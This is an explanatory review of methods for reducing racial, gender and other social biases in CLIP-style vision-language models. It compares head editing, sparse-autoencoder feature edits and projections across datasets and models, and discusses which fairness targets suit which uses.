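A Vision Transformer passes the patches of a picture through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from different patches, and a small network that processes the result. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads in 12 layers. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the image embedding, before CLIP rescales it, is a sum:

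$$
v = v_0 + \sum_{l}\left(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l\right)
$$

Here *v*₀ is the starting vector, *a* is the output of head *h* in layer *l*, and *m* is the output of that layer's small network. The similarity between an image and a text is then also a sum, with a separate contribution from each head. If CLIP has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird", a head's contribution to the choice is

$$
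a_{l,h}\cdot\left(e_{\text{waterbird}} - e_{\text{landbird}}\right)
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture shows a duck in a forest. The heads that respond to the bird add 0.02 in favour of "waterbird", but a head that responds to trees subtracts 0.03, so CLIP classifies the picture as "landbird". If a developer replaces the tree head's output with its average over many pictures, and that average favours neither label, the total becomes 0.02 and CLIP classifies the picture correctly.

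### Finding and correcting the biased heads

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) automates this search with a method called Locate-Then-Correct (LTC). LTC uses labelled pictures in which the background or the person's gender points to the wrong answer. For each picture, it records the head that most influenced CLIP's choice. It classes heads as biased if they are recorded more often for CLIP's mistakes than for its correct answers, and as useful if the reverse is true.

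LTC replaces the output of each biased head with that head's average output over the dataset. It also strengthens the useful heads. GPT-4o lists visible differences between two classes, CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction, and LTC doubles the part of each useful head's output that lies along each direction.

The team tested three OpenCLIP models on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. The table gives the percent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The projection is Chuang and colleagues' corrected version.

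| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Projection | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| LTC, averaging biased heads only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| LTC, strengthening useful heads only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| LTC, both edits | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both edits on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Editing random heads made every model worse, so the search finds heads that matter. But strengthening the useful heads helped more than averaging the biased ones, especially in ViT-L/14. Much of LTC's success on this test comes from giving CLIP more information about birds, and there is no comparable list of visible differences to add for a query like "a kind person".

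For gender, Yeo and colleagues used generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. In the ten occupations where the original ViT-B/16 was most biased, LTC cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 74.0 to 10.0 percentage points, while editing random heads cut it to 30.5. The researchers picked those ten because the original model did worst on them, so almost any change would tend to shrink the gap. The average gap over all the test occupations is a fairer measure. LTC reduced it from 16.3 to 9.4 points in ViT-B/16 and from 15.2 to 10.1 in ViT-H/14, while editing random heads reduced it only to 12.2 and 15.0.

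The bird experiment also produced a result that would be useful for reducing racial bias. Some heads linked the background with the type of bird, while a different head held most of the information about the background. Averaging the linking heads did much less damage to CLIP's ability to recognise land and water. A similar edit for religion might weaken a stereotype about Muslims without making it harder for CLIP to find mosques. For gender, however, the two sets of heads were identical, so LTC could not separate the stereotype from the information about gender.

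Nobody has reported the same experiment for race, and it would need different data. LTC learns from the model's errors, and there is no correct answer to whether a portrait shows a "criminal". Photographs of people at work could supply correct answers, but LTC also requires a group label for each person. The occupation test did not need human gender labels because CLIP's own were right 99% of the time, but its racial labels are less reliable.

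### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active features, chosen from thousands, and then rebuilds the embedding from them. For an embedding *z*, it computes

$$
h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(z-b)\right), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d\,h + b
$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in *h* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of *W*_d is that feature's direction in CLIP's space. Training keeps the rebuilt embedding *ẑ* close to *z* while holding most activations at zero. SEM and DebiasLens both use a "Matryoshka" version, which learns to rebuild the embedding at several levels of detail, from a few features or from many.

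An autoencoder is meant to produce features that each have one meaning, unlike CLIP's regional neurons or the coordinates that Zhao and colleagues tested. It has far more features than CLIP has coordinates, so it can in principle give each idea its own feature. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few features active at a time, so researchers still have to work out what each feature represents.

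### SEM: adjusting features of the query

Sparse Embedding Modulation (*SEM*), by Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), edits only text embeddings. For each CLIP model, the team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on 8.5 million captions. SEM gives each feature two scores between 0 and 1.

The content score is the share of 328 varied, neutral prompts for which the feature is less active than it is for the query. The bias score uses 20 captions for each group, such as "A photo of a Black person from the side." It is high if the feature is unusually active for one group compared with both the neutral prompts and the other groups. SEM combines the two scores into a multiplier *M* and calculates the new activation:

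$$
M = \left(1 + S_{\text{content}} - S_{\text{bias}}\right)^2, \qquad h' = M h + (1-M)\,h_{\text{neutral}}
$$

Here *h*_neutral is the feature's median activation over the neutral prompts. For the query "a photo of a doctor", a feature with a content score of 0.3 and a bias score of 0.9 gets an *M* of 0.16, so *h*_neutral has 84% of the weight in its new activation. A feature with equal scores doesn't change, and one with a higher content score gets stronger. This protects features that the query needs, even if they are also linked to a group.

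This version, SEM-b, needs a list of groups. Instead of a list, SEM-i uses ten paraphrases of the query written by a language model. It takes the median activation of each feature across them and weakens features with low content scores. SEM-bi combines both approaches.

The table shows racial MaxSkew in the top 500 results for stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal". The two "paraphrases" rows come from the paper's ablation tests, in which the researchers removed parts of SEM-i. BendVLM is the query-by-query method that uses photographs with race labels.

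| Method | FairFace, ViT-B/16 | FairFace, ViT-L/14 | UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | UTKFace, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.475 | 0.461 |
| Projection | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.541 | 0.493 |
| SEM-b | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.501 | 0.446 |
| SEM-i | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.407 | 0.451 |
| Paraphrases, autoencoder, no adjustment | 0.659 | 0.573 | 0.397 | 0.368 |
| Paraphrases, no autoencoder | 0.669 | 0.626 | 0.448 | 0.420 |
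| BendVLM | 0.494 | 0.577 | 0.416 | 0.484 |
| SEM-bi with BendVLM | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.422 | 0.330 |

SEM-i reduced racial skew in all four tests, but the ablations suggest that most of the reduction came from the paraphrases. Taking the median of the paraphrases' ordinary CLIP embeddings, with no autoencoder, gave similar results. Passing the paraphrases through the autoencoder without adjusting any features gave better results than SEM-i. SEM-b doesn't use paraphrases, so it better tests the effect of editing features linked to race. It lowered skew by 6% and 12% on FairFace. On UTKFace, it raised skew in one model and lowered it slightly in the other.

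The adjustment is more useful in classification. On Waterbirds, SEM-b raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst group from 39.6% to 63.1%, while projection raised it to 47.7%. With ViT-B/16, SEM-b raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 43.0%, but it fell to about 8% when the researchers left the content score out of the multiplier. SEM-b also preserved searches for hair colour. With ViT-B/16, precision in the top 500 results rose from 62.9% to 72.8%.

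### DebiasLens: switching features off

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, apply autoencoders to either encoder. Their method, DebiasLens, learns image features from FairFace and text features from captions about men and women. This training doesn't use group labels, but the next step does. For each group, the method looks for features that are active in at least 90% of the group's examples and fall short of 90% in every other group. It picks the one with the highest average activation, sets it to zero, and mixes the rebuilt embedding with the original:

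$$
v' = \alpha\,\hat{v} + (1-\alpha)\,v
$$

The standard setting is α = 0.6. In searches of FairFace with adjectives, the text version cut ViT-B/16's gender MaxSkew from 0.219 to 0.071, compared with 0.089 for SANER and 0.108 for BendVLM. BendVLM did better on occupations, where it scored 0.102 and the text version scored 0.162.

The paper's question-answering test on chat models covers only perceived gender and age, but its tests of CLIP's image encoder also cover race. In those tests, An and colleagues also switched off random features as a control. The table gives MaxSkew for ViT-B/16.

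| Bias measured | Original | Random features, α = 0.6 | Matching features, α = 0.6 | Random features, α = 1 | Matching features, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.219 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| Age | 1.012 | 0.958 | 0.832 | 0.901 | 0.727 |
| Race | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.558 | 0.576 | 0.435 |

(The original scores for age and race follow from the changes listed elsewhere in the paper, which prints them as percentages although they are differences in points.)

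For gender, switching off random features reduced bias almost as much as switching off the gender features. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from replacing part of the embedding with an imperfect copy, rather than from removing gender features in particular. The result for race is more convincing, because switching off the race features reduced racial skew much more than switching off random ones, but the total reduction was only about 10% at the standard setting.

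Full replacement (α = 1) reduced racial skew by 30%, but accuracy on ten easily recognised ImageNet categories fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. At α = 0.6, accuracy fell to 97.5%, which still means five times as many errors.

### Whether a "race" feature contains only race

An and colleagues show the faces that activate each feature most strongly, and these faces usually share a race, gender or age group. This is weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning, because it leaves out the faces that activate the feature less strongly. The selection rule is also loose enough that a feature active for 92% of Black faces and 85% of all other faces could qualify as a feature for Black faces.

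The experiments show some overlap between the features for different attributes. Ten of the 25 age features responded mostly to one gender. Switching off the age features at full strength left racial skew at 0.630, compared with 0.576 when random features were switched off. At the standard setting, switching off age and race features together lowered racial skew by 0.117, almost twice the reduction from switching off the race features alone. The features labelled "race" are therefore not the only ones that affect racial skew.

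Most of the information about race also survives. A classifier identified race correctly from 71.0% of the original embeddings and 70.8% of those edited at α = 0.6. With full replacement, accuracy was still 62.6%, compared with about 14% for guessing. An and colleagues suggest that the information moves to different features in different pictures. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues on ViT-B/32, removing five directions reduced accuracy to 27.5%, so projection removes far more of the information about race than switching off a few features does.

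SEM's supporting experiment warrants the same caution. Guimard and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions, then tested how much its outputs revealed about race. The outputs revealed less when the classifier used autoencoder features, and the team's score for separating profession from race rose more than fivefold. But race could still be read almost perfectly from the features. The experiment shows that a profession classifier can avoid racial information more easily when it uses these features, but not that a handful of them contains all of that information.

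In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) question whether developers should switch features off. On CelebA, doing so in the usual way more than doubled ViT-B/16's gender divergence in searches, from 0.114 to 0.260, though the result varied widely between runs. They instead used the selected features to calculate one gender direction and projected it out of the original embedding, which lowered the divergence to 0.079. This avoids the losses from rebuilding the embedding, but the step that protects accuracy works only for attributes with two values, so it doesn't yet cover race.

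### Different models, different encoders

The best place to intervene also varies by model. In ViT-B/16, DebiasLens reduced gender skew more by editing text embeddings. In the high-resolution ViT-L/14, editing image embeddings worked better, cutting the skew for stereotype queries from 0.300 to 0.112, while editing text embeddings cut it to 0.212. Editing both was usually no better than editing only the more effective one. Only the ViT-L/14 result fits the finding in *Freeze and Reveal* that the image encoder is more biased than the text encoder. An and colleagues suggest that resolution explains the difference between the models, but the models also differ in size and patch width.

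Attention heads also vary between models. Yeo and colleagues found that larger models concentrated the effect of the background in fewer heads, which made the biased heads easier to separate from the useful ones. Yet averaging the biased gender heads cut skew in FairFace searches by almost half in ViT-B/16 (from 0.313 to 0.168) and by only about a tenth in the two larger models. A developer would therefore have to look for the heads or features again in each new model. For race, there are no published heads to start from, because the existing ones come from tests of gender and backgrounds.

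## Whether debiasing carries over to other images, models and groups

Most debiasing methods learn what to remove from one collection of faces, and researchers usually test them on the same collection or a similar one. A developer may have quite different pictures, use another CLIP-style model, or care about groups and requests that the original tests left out.

### From face crops to ordinary photographs

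FairFace consists of tightly cropped faces, while FACET and COCO show whole people in ordinary surroundings, where faces may be small or partly hidden. Lian and colleagues used FACET and COCO to compare debiasing methods on ViT-L/14.

On FACET, the team measured the gap between men and women in how often CLIP recognised their occupation, averaged over 18 occupations. On COCO, the team searched 1,368 pictures using captions without gender words, then measured MaxSkew for four groups that combine perceived gender and skin tone. Macro F1 measures accuracy, giving every occupation equal weight. A dash means the team did not run the test.

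| Method | FACET gap, points | FACET macro F1 | COCO MaxSkew | COCO Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9 | 70.8 | 0.134 | 83.8 |
| SFID | 9.3 | 69.2 | 0.132 | 77.4 |
| FairerCLIP | 9.2 | 69.8 | 0.102 | 76.8 |
| Prompt Array | – | – | 0.128 | 77.2 |
| CLIP-clip | – | – | 0.099 | 76.1 |
| Projection | 9.0 | 68.6 | 0.136 | 74.5 |
| Corrected projection | 9.2 | 69.3 | 0.138 | 75.2 |
| RoboShot | 8.5 | 69.3 | – | – |
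| PRISM | 8.1 | 69.0 | – | – |
| Lian and colleagues | 8.3 | 70.7 | 0.101 | 81.1 |

SFID and FairerCLIP, which learned from face crops, did not narrow the average gap on FACET, and the small increases in the gap could be chance. PRISM and RoboShot, which need no labelled photographs, did slightly better. But no method narrowed the gap much in the occupation where it was widest. CLIP's recognition rates for men and women in that occupation differed by 49.8 points before debiasing and 47.3 points after the most successful method.

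Lian and colleagues attribute the poor results of SFID, FairerCLIP and Prompt Array to the face crops. This fits the earlier finding that fewer than half of the coordinates most important for gender in FairFace are also among the most important in FACET. But the face crops can't be the whole explanation, because the two projections use no photographs and also failed on both datasets. FairerCLIP, although trained on faces, also reduced skew on COCO by about a quarter.

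CLIP-clip achieved the lowest skew on COCO, reducing the most over-represented group's share of the results from about 1.14 times its share of the collection to 1.10 times, but Recall@5 fell by 7.7 points. The skews look small partly because each search returned 1,000 of the 1,368 pictures, so no group could exceed 1.37 times its share of the collection, which limits MaxSkew to 0.31.

### Testing on unfamiliar photographs

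Zhang and colleagues proposed a standard procedure for such tests. A team trains its method on FairFace and tests it on FairFace, UTKFace and FACET, then repeats the process with UTKFace as the training set. The procedure also combines fairness and usefulness in one score, called Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation (ABLE):

$$
\text{ABLE} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}} + \dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}
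$$

ABLE is the harmonic mean of the model's ImageNet accuracy and a term that equals 1 if no group is over-represented and falls as MaxSkew rises. A method therefore can't get a high score by giving up nearly all of its accuracy for fairness. For race on FairFace, the original ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 68.3% and a MaxSkew of 0.528, which gives an ABLE of 63.3%. The debiasing method of Zhang and colleagues raises ABLE to 69.1%.

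ABLE is less suitable for comparing different models. Before debiasing, ViT-L/14 has more gender skew on FairFace than ViT-B/32 (0.185 against 0.138), but it has a better ABLE score (79.1% against 73.4%) because it is more accurate. The published ABLE scores also use only the skew on the dataset that supplied the training labels, so they don't measure how well a method transfers to other datasets.

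The separate results for each dataset are more informative. The table shows MaxSkew for ViT-B/16 with methods that learned from FairFace. Reward gating, the query-by-query method of Han and colleagues, learned from FairFace by using its photographs to define the groups.

| Bias | Method | FairFace | UTKFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Original | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 |
| Gender | CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 |
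| Gender | Zhang and colleagues | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 |
| Gender | Reward gating | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.114 |
| Age | Original | 0.657 | 0.421 | 0.744 |
| Age | CLIP-clip | 0.647 | 0.402 | 0.742 |
| Age | Zhang and colleagues | 0.608 | 0.377 | 0.738 |
| Age | Reward gating | 0.526 | 0.245 | 0.742 |

Improvements carried over from one face dataset to the other, but most of them nearly disappeared on full-body photographs. Zhang and colleagues' method cut gender skew by almost two-thirds on both face datasets but by only 7% on FACET, the full-body dataset.

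When UTKFace supplied the examples, reward gating reduced gender skew on FACET from 0.478 to 0.053. It barely changed age skew there, from 0.744 to 0.742, though it reduced age skew on UTKFace from 0.421 to 0.151. Han and colleagues suggest that hair and clothing still indicate gender in a full-body picture, while age depends on fine details of the face that may be too small to see.

Race could behave like either. Skin tone is often visible from a distance, but the features people use to distinguish East Asian from Southeast Asian faces may not be. The method of Zhang and colleagues, apparently trained on FairFace, lowered racial skew by about a third on UTKFace (0.575 to 0.378), as it did on FairFace, which is encouraging evidence of transfer between sets of faces. FACET has no race labels, so neither team could test race there, but its skin tone labels would allow a partial test.

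### From one model to another

Al Sahili and colleagues tested three debiasing methods. They applied Biased Prompts (the corrected projection of Chuang, Jampani and colleagues) to two OpenAI models and four OpenCLIP models. They tested Prompt Array and SANER only on OpenCLIP, saying that OpenAI's weights are closed, although those weights are public and Berg and colleagues developed Prompt Array on them.

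The table shows how Biased Prompts changed the results for crime labels in OpenAI's models. Skew is the relative gap between groups. For race, it is averaged over all pairs of groups.

| Model and photographs | Racial skew | Gender skew | Images with a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, FairFace | 1.81 → 2.95 | 1.19 → 0.11 | 8% → 28% |
| ViT-L/14, FairFace | 5.28 → 0.98 | 0.23 → 1.09 | 13% → 30% |
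| ViT-B/32, PATA | 3.59 → 1.21 | 1.09 → 0.16 | 3% → 10% |
| ViT-L/14, PATA | 1.54 → 4.76 | 0.20 → 3.47 | 5% → 8% |

On FairFace, the method greatly reduced racial skew for ViT-L/14, but it more than quadrupled gender skew and raised the number of portraits with a crime label from about 1,400 to about 3,300 out of 10,954. On PATA, it tripled the same model's racial skew.

The relative gap between groups can shrink while every group is treated worse. Suppose a model labels 22% of one group and 3.5% of another as criminals. The gap relative to the lower rate is 18.5/3.5, or about 5.3. If debiasing raises the rates to 40% and 20%, the relative gap falls to 1.0, although both groups get the label far more often and the difference between them has grown from 18.5 to 20 percentage points.

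Biased Prompts raised the share of crime labels in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, possibly because its projection removes race and gender from every text, including harmless labels such as "a photo of a Black man". If the list of labels resembled OpenAI's, these harmless labels would be the main alternatives to the crime labels, and weakening them would make "criminal" the top match more often. The results for the other two methods are consistent with this explanation. SANER, which is designed to leave texts that name a group unchanged, changed the crime rate by at most about four points, and Prompt Array changed it by at most about two.

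The results for OpenCLIP show how much racial skew in crime labels depends on the model and the pictures.

| Training data | Model | Photographs | Original | Biased Prompts | Prompt Array | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | FairFace | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | FairFace | 2.76 | 4.31 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | FairFace | 1.30 | 1.95 | 1.51 | 0.90 |
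| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | FairFace | 4.02 | 6.84 | 6.64 | 2.93 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | PATA | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | PATA | 2.18 | 2.53 | 2.21 | 1.84 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | PATA | 1.34 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | PATA | 4.64 | 3.48 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

SANER lowered racial skew in all four models on FairFace but in only one of them on PATA. Prompt Array lowered it in two models on FairFace and in none on PATA. Prompt Array's weaker result on PATA could be a failure to transfer, since it was trained on FairFace photographs. SANER was trained on COCO, so both test sets were new to it, and a failure to transfer from FairFace can't explain its weaker result on PATA.

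Some of these changes are probably noise. The OpenCLIP models rarely assign crime labels, so a few dozen faces can change the relative gap considerably, and the table of debiased results has no error margins. An increase from 1.34 to 1.41 means little, but one from 4.02 to 6.64 is harder to dismiss. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that Prompt Array and SANER reduce racial skew more reliably than Biased Prompts in OpenCLIP. That holds for SANER, which reduced skew in five of eight tests, but Prompt Array reduced it in only two and Biased Prompts in one.

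The loss of accuracy also varies by model. In the FACET test by Lian and colleagues, the older methods lowered macro F1 by one to about two points in ViT-L/14 and by at least eight in CLIP's ResNet-50. In BLIP, SFID narrowed the gender gap from 8.8 to 8.2 points but lowered macro F1 from 68.4 to 60.6. Lian and colleagues' own method kept macro F1 within one point of the original in all three models.

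Even a method that transfers may need new settings. Han and colleagues applied reward gating to BLIP and reduced gender skew on UTKFace from 0.236 to 0.106, after adjusting the threshold for correcting a query. With the threshold they had used for CLIP, the method corrected only 86.2% of the queries on UTKFace, and it corrected 8.1% of those on ImageNet, where it should correct almost none. BLIP's similarity scores are distributed differently, so a given difference between two scores doesn't mean the same thing as it does in CLIP.

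### What tests on gender leave unknown

Lian and colleagues list twelve debiasing methods, counting their own and two versions of PRISM. Researchers have published racial results for at least eight of them. All eight were tested on FairFace, which has seven racial groups, although the results for CLIP-clip and SFID come from later studies by other teams. Five newer methods also have racial results: BendVLM, WRING, reward gating, SEM and DebiasLens. Tests with more than two racial groups are therefore fairly common, but they rely heavily on FairFace, a collection of cropped faces whose racial categories are disputed.

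Researchers test debiasing most thoroughly on gender, the attribute for which they most often check full-body photographs, image generation and prompts that name a group. This imbalance matters because the evidence suggests that success on gender does not predict success on race. Han and colleagues ran CLIP-clip on two models and two face datasets. It lowered gender skew in three of the four tests but raised racial skew in all four, even though it used race labels to choose which coordinates to remove. For ViT-B/32 on FairFace, racial skew rose from 0.568 to 0.713.

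Biased Prompts was similarly uneven in the crime test by Al Sahili and colleagues, reducing gender skew in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset but racial skew in only 3. The projection matrix they used, which was released with the original method, may have covered race less thoroughly than gender. Race is also harder for any method that relies on prompts, because CLIP makes little use of the word "White" and captions name race less consistently than gender.

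Ali and colleagues found that fair PCA, a linear projection that leaves the remaining embedding uncorrelated with race, handled race better than CLIP-clip. It was better at equalising how often people in FairFace's seven racial groups received labels such as "criminal" instead of "innocent person". Removing race from ViT-B/16 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points with fair PCA, compared with 5.5 points when CLIP-clip kept 400 of the 512 coordinates and 20.4 points when it kept 256.

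Balancing race and gender separately doesn't guarantee balance across combinations of the two. If half of the results show Black men and half show White women, both race and gender are evenly split, but there are no Black women or White men. Lian and colleagues list eleven earlier methods and report that the papers introducing them did not test such combinations. Their own comparison tested many of these methods on gender combined with age (CelebA) or skin tone (COCO), but not on combinations with race.

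Han and colleagues did include race, using reward gating to balance combinations of race and gender, such as White men and Black men, on UTKFace. Gender skew and racial skew each fell by about a third. But they report only these two separate scores, which would not reveal the kind of imbalance in the example. More combinations also mean fewer pictures of each. They describe a case with three attributes and 24 combinations, and warn that their estimates of group shares may become less accurate as the number of combinations grows.

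None of these comparisons covers religion or nationality. Results for race are a poor guide to either, because a picture can suggest a religion through a building or clothing, without showing a face. Ali and colleagues mention a search for "beautiful building" that returns Christian churches and omits the buildings of other religions, but they did not test for this, citing a lack of data and correct labels. A dataset such as MMBias would at least allow tests on pictures of people and places associated with particular religions and nationalities.

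### Requests that name a group

Many debiasing methods remove the gender information that a prompt such as "a photo of a female photographer" depends on. Lian and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to test whether debiasing stops a generator from following such prompts. They generated pictures for 34 occupations, first without naming a gender and then naming the gender that the generator already favoured for each occupation, because an overcorrected generator might no longer draw that gender on request.

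Three people checked the pictures for the five prompts that the original generator followed least well, according to CLIP's similarity score. The table converts the published skew scores into the average share of the more common gender. BLIP-2 classified gender for all 34 occupations, and people classified it for the five with the most uneven gender split.

| Method | More common gender, 34 occupations | Five most uneven occupations | Pictures with the requested gender |
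|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 91% | 75.4% |
| Projection | 78% | 70% | 53.4% |
| Corrected projection | 79% | 71% | 56.6% |
| SFID | 79% | 71% | 67.2% |
| Lian and colleagues | 78% | 70% | 74.6% |

All four methods balanced the neutral prompts about equally well, but they differed greatly on prompts that specified a gender. With projection, 53.4% of the pictures showed the requested gender, close to the 50% expected if the generator ignored the word and drew men and women equally often. The method of Lian and colleagues lost less than a percentage point, probably because it removes only the differences between the group prompts and keeps some of the gender information.

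The original generator's 75.4% is low because the team chose difficult prompts. In the SANER study, the generator always produced the requested gender with the original encoder, but still did badly with projection. Although the two tests used different occupations, projection made the generator worse at following explicit requests in both.

No comparable test for race has been published for these methods, and the consequences of ignoring a word in the prompt could be worse. A generator that ignored "female" would still produce a woman about half the time, but one that ignored "Indian" and drew FairFace's seven groups equally often would produce an Indian person only about one time in seven. Search engines have the same problem when a query names a group. Turning off debiasing for those queries helps only if the system also recognises queries that name a group indirectly, such as "a Nigerian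 doctor".

### Equal shares, population shares or no role for race

Debiasing methods also differ in the result they aim for, so a method can reach its own target and fail a test based on another. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of doctors, of whom 700 are White, 200 Asian and 100 Black, and that a search shows 60 of them. Suppose also that these groups make up 75%, 10% and 15% of the local population. The possible targets are:

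| Target | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Population shares | 45 | 6 | 9 |
| Selection unrelated to race | 42 | 12 | 6 |

Ali and colleagues call the first aim diversity and the last independence. Under independence, every photograph has a 6% chance of appearing, whatever the person's race. Under diversity, which gives each group an equal share, a photograph of a Black doctor has a 20% chance and one of a White doctor less than 3%. No method can satisfy both aims unless the collection is balanced.

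The case for equal shares is strongest when pictures are meant to show who could belong to a profession. Ali and colleagues give the example of recruitment material for scientists. If it repeatedly leaves out some groups, people in those groups may conclude that science is not for people like them. Equal shares also prevent an unbalanced collection from determining what users see.

One objection to giving each group an equal share of the results is that the shares depend on which categories a dataset uses. FairFace has separate groups for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, who would get a combined three-sevenths of the results. UTKFace has one group for Asian people and one for Indian people, who would get two-fifths. Native Americans, whom FairFace leaves out, would have no guaranteed place. Han and colleagues, whose method aims for equal shares, acknowledge that this target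 may not suit every task.

Population shares are better suited to someone who uses image search to learn what a country's doctors look like. An even split may mislead that person, as may a page of White men. Geyik and colleagues included the make-up of a baseline population among the possible targets for ranking job candidates. But a developer has to choose the population. The share of Black people among all residents may differ from their share among doctors, and the second figure may reflect past exclusion from medical schools. The developer of a global search engine would also have to decide which country's figures to use.

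The case for independence is that a person's race shouldn't affect how a system treats them. This is most convincing when CLIP labels individuals, for example in decisions about jobs, education or medical care. Independence also requires no view about the correct make-up of a profession. But it reproduces the imbalance of the image collection, so users will rarely see Black doctors if photographers rarely took pictures of them.

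Leaving out race labels doesn't remove CLIP's racial associations, which it learned without any such labels. Fair PCA needs race labels, or CLIP's predictions of them, to make the embeddings independent of race. Some people would still prefer to use neither labels nor corrections, which avoids having strangers or classifiers guess people's race and avoids explicitly favouring anyone. Ali and colleagues describe separate searches for each group as a form of affirmative action, which opponents of such policies would reject on principle.

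The right target depends on what the pictures are for, so a better formula can't settle the disagreement. Independence suits decisions about individuals, while showing groups equally or in proportion to their share of the population can make sense for a page of search results. None of these targets is enough for a label such as "criminal" on an ordinary portrait. The photograph gives no evidence of a crime, so the model should never apply the label, whatever the person's group.
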